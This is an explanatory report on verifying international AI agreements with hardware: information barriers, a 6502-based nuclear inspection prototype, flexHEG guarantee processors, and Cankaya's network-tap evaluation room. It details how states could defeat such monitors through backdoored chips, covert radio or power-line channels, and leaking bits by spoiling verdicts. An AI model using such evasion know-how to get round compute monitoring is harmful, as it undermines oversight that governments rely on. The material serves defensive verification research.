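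The barrier prevents the verifying state's inspectors from seeing a suspicious curve on a screen and asking about it. If they see a red light, they learn only that something is wrong. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what happens next, such as a second measurement with another unit, because the host could not reveal the data that would explain the first result.

### Processors from before the rivalry

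Both sides have to trust the processor in an information barrier's computer. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University proposed using the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. Its designers could hardly have known that anyone would use it to inspect nuclear warheads decades later, so they had no motive to hide a function that would falsify the result.

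The chip is also small enough to check. It has about 3,500 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H200, and its wiring is visible under an ordinary microscope. Enthusiasts had already photographed a 6502 and reconstructed its circuits well enough to simulate them. Examiners could compare any other copy with those photographs and the reconstruction.

Kütt and Glaser built a working prototype around the old processor. It recorded the energy pattern of gamma rays from a radioactive source, stored this as a template, and reported whether a later source matched it. They tested it with laboratory sources, not warheads. The prototype showed that a 1970s processor is fast enough for this task, which had been far from obvious.

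An old chip design protects only against sabotage by its original makers. A state could make a chip with a backdoor today and print an old date on the package. So the parties would still need to buy chips from sellers who did not know what the chips were for, mix them, and take apart a random sample. The prototype also needed other components, including electronics to digitize the detector's signals, and a saboteur could attack those instead.

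The same idea has limited use for AI. A processor that executes a few hundred thousand instructions a second cannot follow the traffic between modern chips. It might be adequate for slower jobs, such as counting how often someone opens a cabinet or combining the yes-or-no answers of several other devices. More generally, the simplest component that can perform the decisive step should perform it, since rivals have a realistic chance of agreeing about a circuit with a few thousand transistors.

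### The duties of a certifier

In these precedents, the evaluator usually worked for one of the two states and examined the claim that mattered to that state. The table separates what START or New START required from what scientists have only tried or proposed. Both treaties have expired, so their rules are no longer in force.

| Duty | Treaty law | Experiment or proposal only |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Give the other side a sample of each detector model; let its experts partly disassemble the sets for use | Design the device together and open all its code and circuits |
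| Duplicates | Keep up to three sets at each point of entry and let inspectors choose | Draw units at random, use one and send others away for destructive examination |
| Joint custody | Use seals and tamper-proof containers; open stores only with both sides present | Leave a device that has measured secrets with the host, and judge it by its duplicates |
| Disclosure | Explain how a host's detector works; report the possible cause of a malfunction | Show only a yes or no about a secret object, and full data about one that is not secret |
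| Dispute procedure | Accept or refuse a model within 30 days; replace faulty sets where possible; record problems and take them to a joint commission | Agree in advance how to investigate a negative answer without revealing the data behind it |

The detector rules did not require a state that examined a sample to report the flaws it found. The state had to tell its rival only whether it accepted the model. If Russian experts had found a way to make Sandia's detector read low, they could have approved it and kept the method to themselves. That risk was small because the detector did little more than count neutrons, and inspectors could test it with a source of known strength. For a chip's location key, an undisclosed flaw would be the main danger, so an AI treaty should require examiners to report every flaw they find. The requirement would be hard to enforce, but the verifying state could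 plant a few flaws in the samples and see whether the host reported them.

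## Verification designs that need less trust in any evaluator

Planted flaws can test whether a rival's examiners report what they find, but only for the kinds of flaw that were planted. Engineers have therefore looked for designs in which an examiner's honesty matters less. One approach is to build a small checking device that both states can inspect and trust. Another is to let each state rely on its own device and release a result only when the outputs match. Both still require evaluation, but they change what has to be evaluated and who can do it.

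### A small device that both sides can inspect

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposal for such a shared device. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe its two main parts in *Part II* of their series for ARIA, a British research funding agency. A guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip, monitors its work and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both and reveals tampering. The AI chip can come from a maker that one side distrusts.

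In one version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. If a treaty limited the number of operations used to train a model, each guarantee processor would count its own chip's operations and attach a log to any data the chip sends on. The log lists each contributing chip separately, because a single running total would count some work twice. For example, if one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, adding the first chip's 2,000 to the returned total of 3,000 gives 5,000, although the chips did only 3,000. At the end, the processor signs a statement that the run stayed under the limit, and the developer does not have to reveal the model.

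The count is only as reliable as its source. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the AI chip's own performance counters, among other options, but this again requires some trust in the chip. Power measurements are harder to falsify but give only an approximate count.

The guarantee processor's design would be open, so laboratories in both countries could study it without asking Nvidia or Huawei for trade secrets. But in *Part III*, the companion volume on international uses, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that experts may overlook a subtle weakness in an open design, citing the suspected backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rivals design the critical parts together and justify every choice to each other. Under that rule, the generator's designers would have had to explain where its points *P* and *Q* came from.

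An open design also does not prove that the factory built that design. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each bloc at the factory, and they want the facility that tests each processor to be chosen at random. Laboratories would also test about one finished device in 1,000 and image at least some of those in detail. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be about 10%.

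The enclosure is harder to evaluate than the processor. Mathematicians can prove some properties of a circuit, but they have no comparable way to prove that nobody can break into an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne know of four devices on sale with the highest rating for physical protection under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. An enclosure for AI chips must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

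The risk to the host state depends on what the enclosure does when someone opens it. If a treaty requires only truthful reports, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering. If the treaty has to guarantee how a state will use its chips in future, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently. The host state would then be agreeing to install hardware with a kill switch, and its evaluators would have to rule out false alarms and hidden triggers as well as spying. A treaty that needs only reports should therefore leave this function out.

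Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept a software update only if an agreed number of parties have signed it. If both states must sign, neither can add a shutdown command on its own after the evaluation. The same rule prevents either state from repairing a flaw alone, so a state that was exploiting the flaw could block the repair by refusing to sign.

States that cannot agree on one guarantee processor could install two, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if the outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie point out that both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. Either bloc could also stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong output.

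They also suggest that each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. They reject the same arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could use a deliberate flaw to restrict its rival's computing. A rival may be a good choice to build a part that supports the function claim, as long as that part cannot control the chip.

### Following one challenge through Cankaya's design

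Cankaya assumes that a state should distrust every chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. His design therefore contains no chip that both states must trust. The host's AI servers can communicate with the outside only through optical fibres with network taps, devices that copy the passing data. A guarded evaluation room in the host's data centre contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the verifying state, and one by a third party.

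Suppose a treaty allows only registered models, and someone in a Chinese data centre asks a model a question. The answer leaves the servers through a tap, and the following happens:

1. The tap computes hashes of the passing data without interpreting it, and sends them to both states. The hashes commit the host to the data but do not reveal it. The tap adds no time stamps, because their last digits could hide a message. Each state records for itself when the hashes arrive.
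2. The host computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to check that the tap has sent nothing else. It stores the data and lists what each stretch of it contained.
3. Later, perhaps months later, the verifying state picks some hashes at random, including those for this answer. It sends its choice into the evaluation room over a one-way link.
4. The host supplies the original data and the details needed to repeat the computation. All three clusters receive identical copies and check them against the hashes.
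5. Each cluster runs the declared model on the same question and compares the result with the recorded answer. It also checks that the model is registered and the use is allowed.
6. If the three verdicts match, a short result leaves the room, and both states see it. If nothing is wrong, the result can be just the hashes that the verifying state asked about.

If the host cannot supply data that matches the hashes, it fails the challenge outright. If the clusters cannot reproduce the answer, the parties investigate, because the host may have run a different model or given false details, or there may be a technical fault. If the verdicts differ, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate why.

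Reproducing an answer exactly is difficult because AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. The host therefore has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya argues that a different type of processor can then reproduce the answer bit for bit. Without exact reproduction, innocent rounding differences would cause disputes, and a cheat could disguise hidden messages as rounding differences.

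The verifying state needs to check only a small sample. If 0.1% of the host's records were false, 3,000 reliable checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, however large the data centre.

### Optical parts and hidden messages

Each state's cluster handles data that the other wants to protect or falsify, so both states have to know where the data goes. Cankaya relies on optical parts without digital logic for this. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one continues into both. Each state can examine such parts under a microscope or take a random sample of them to its own laboratory.

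A splitter lets the host see what the verifying state's equipment sends out. The host can check the digital message, but the equipment might also hide information in the timing or colour of the light. The host therefore passes the signal through its own relay, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back and can change the timing. Because the relay could also alter the message, another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifying state's equipment, which compares it with what it sent.

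In the one-way link, the sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The host can add splitters to watch for any signal going the wrong way.

The verifying state's cluster could still send a message by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, so that the comparison fails and nothing leaves the room. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit and wants the parties to limit the number of faults. But a malicious cluster could convey more by choosing which challenges to spoil. Ten faults among 1,000 challenges can occur in about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> different patterns, enough to convey about 78 bits. If the parties tolerated that many faults each year, a 128-bit encryption key could leak in under two years. The limit on faults therefore has to take account of the number of challenges.

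### What remains to be evaluated

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. Cankaya keeps it small by separating fast computers from simple ones. A state's simple device sends the question to a fast AI chip that the state does not fully trust. The device withholds the answer the host has declared, so that a compromised chip cannot copy it, and then compares the chip's answer with the declared one.

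This protection is weaker if the host's own companies made the fast chip, because the host also supplies the question and could hide the expected answer in it. Baker and colleagues warn that backdoors could compromise tests on the host's type of chip, and suggest converting the host's code to run on the verifying state's hardware.

Both designs leave work for evaluators:

| What someone must establish | FlexHEG | Cankaya's design |
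|---|---|---|
| The checking device works and hides nothing | Both states examine the same device | Each state examines its own device |
| The device matches its design | Both states watch the factory and test samples | Each state relies on its own suppliers |
| Nobody has opened or bypassed the device | Both states inspect enclosures | Both states guard rooms, cables and taps |
| Data goes only where it should | Both states examine the processor and enclosure | Both states examine the optical parts and the room |
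| The software applies the agreed rules | Both states review it | Both states review it |
| No large group of AI chips operates outside the system | Inspectors and intelligence agencies search for one | Inspectors and intelligence agencies search for one |

The designs differ most in the first two rows. With flexHEG, American and Chinese laboratories would have to reach the same conclusion about one processor. In Cankaya's design, an American laboratory's finding about an American device has to convince only Americans, because China can see everything the device sends out and compare it with its own results.

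The software is a problem for both designs. If all three clusters ran the same screening program, they would all miss whatever it missed. Separately written programs would reduce this risk but would disagree more often, especially about whether someone's use of a model was harmful.

### Features inside chips and devices outside them

FlexHEG and Cankaya's taps both move the checking out of the AI chip's main circuits, at least in the versions that can be added to existing chips. Baker and colleagues compare such devices with security features inside the chip:

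| | Features inside the AI chip | Network taps | Power meters and similar sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they observe | Code and data directly | Data passing between chips or servers | Physical effects of the computation |
| Use with existing chips | Only if the chips' features are secure enough | Possible for some versions | Possible |
| Main difficulty | Distrusted suppliers and chips too complex to check | Partial evidence; the strongest taps need redesigned networking hardware | Imprecise evidence; analysis needs separate trusted computers |

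Verification features inside the chip could give the most precise evidence, but chip security features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated those of large companies. Chip makers also have to choose between speed and security, and customers mostly pay for speed. If the circuits had a flaw that couldn't be fixed, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

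Separate devices can have simpler designs and come from different suppliers, but they observe the computation only from outside. Baker and colleagues think these devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Greater precision might require a device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. Cankaya would use far fewer by putting taps around groups of a few hundred chips that answer users' questions. Training often involves many more chips, so he would need either a much larger perimeter or taps on the very fast links inside it. His design is therefore closer to ready for checking how people use models than how companies train them.

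In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues think states could use existing hardware to verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but not rules about the computations inside data centres. They expect such rules to become verifiable with five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

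One of their two routes uses confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips. It lets two parties review a program together, run it on data that neither shows the other, and receive a signed result. The hardware is already on sale, but Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the version in its Hopper chips, which include the H200, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A state that owned the chips could mount such attacks.

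Harack and colleagues' other approach records hashes of network traffic, much as Cankaya's taps do. They would check the records in a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together, whereas Cankaya would keep the data inside the host's own facility. One shared centre is easier to guard than many evaluation rooms, but the host has to send its secrets there, even if only in encrypted form.

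### How complex a mutually trusted chip can be

Cankaya advises against complex chips that both rivals must trust, partly because, he argues, 30 years of work on nuclear verification produced nothing more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. Harack and colleagues partly agree, since they know of no way to prove that a chip in use is identical to one that a laboratory has taken apart. They are more hopeful about simpler chips that rivals jointly make using older manufacturing methods.

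The dispute over FlexHEG is mostly about how complex the guarantee processor has to be, because FlexHEG's supporters do not ask rivals to trust a whole AI chip. Ideally, Petrie and Aarne want this processor to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, though they think less might be enough. A Blackwell chip has about 208 billion transistors, so one unit's proportionate share would be roughly a billion. The 6502, a processor that researchers proposed for inspecting warheads, has about 3,500. A guarantee processor that only computed hashes or compared two answers could be far closer in size to the 6502, but it could not repeat an AI chip's calculations.

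His alternative requires each side to have competent chip makers that it trusts. The United States and China both have factories that can make simple chips, but most other countries would have to rely on one of those two countries. Aarne and Petrie reply that a country outside both blocs could trust a device with a processor from each, as long as it believed the blocs would not collude.

Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months using existing parts, but even a major power may need longer. The taps need complex signal processors to turn light into data, and he writes that securing the supply of them takes years even for one government's own use. The host can deal with a suspect tap by checking its output, but the verifying state still depends on its tap to record everything.

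### Innocent errors and physical guarding

A mismatch between the clusters does not show who caused it or whether it was deliberate. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of computations a day. At a million checks a day, an accidental error rate of one in a million would produce about one mismatch daily. He therefore wants the parties to run trials to learn the usual causes of false alarms before they rely on the system.

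Repeating the challenge would help, because a random fault is unlikely to happen twice in the same place. A mismatch that recurs is more likely to come from the software, the host's declaration or a deliberate change. But each repetition also gives a malicious cluster another chance to send a message by failing. With three clusters, the parties can see which one differs, but that one may be the only cluster that has detected a violation.

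Both designs also need guards. Cankaya doubts that seals and sensors alone will stop a capable state in the near future, so he wants continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch and whether anyone has moved a cable. He suggests teams of guards from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Baker and colleagues would let the verifying state supply and operate the computers that analyse secret data, while the host controls the outer room and everything that leaves it.

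This replaces some trust in laboratories with trust in guards. That is worthwhile because guards do not need to understand a billion transistors, and each state can post its own guards at the same door. The approach is less attractive for military data centres, where a state may not want a rival's guards at all.

The host's servers might communicate secretly through radio signals or small changes in a power line, which guards cannot see. Cankaya proposes filters, shielding and jamming, and considers limiting such channels to below kilobits per second more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a model with a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak. But the channel could carry nearly two million words of plain text a day, so the host might still get undeclared answers from a forbidden model. The verifying state would have to catch this by checking whether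 the declared work accounts for all the chips' capacity.

### Prototypes and tests

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete version of either system. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements. They wanted full systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, and thought a major development effort would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Baker and colleagues report that funders had granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024.

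More of the recent work concerns parts of Cankaya's design. He has written an emulator that reproduces an AI chip's rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese language model, but it is not yet efficient. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run early experiments on proving that a computer's memory has been wiped. It has also compared types of network tap and is studying whether simple splitters work on the fastest links. Cankaya cites an Oxford paper that describes a tap with processors from mutually distrusting parties, but he writes that this kind of redundancy still needs engineering tests and attempts to defeat it.

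TrustGuard, an older project at Princeton, provides evidence that a simple device can check a complex one. Researchers built a prototype unit that checks an untrusted processor's work before letting any output leave. Cankaya notes that the unit's design took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough that mathematicians would have a realistic chance of proving it correct. TrustGuard relied on one trusted checker, but rivals would need at least two.

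Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for an evaluation room, because they would let the host prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer without revealing the model's weights. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take one A100 about 28 days, or 28 A100s about a day.

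A data centre could handle that, but the largest current models are far bigger, and zkLLM does not reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding. It also requires the host to disclose the model's general structure. Even so, a proof could reduce the need for trusted evaluators more than any of the hardware could, because each state could check it with its own software and computers. Guards and taps would still be needed to confirm that the host had submitted all its computations for proof.
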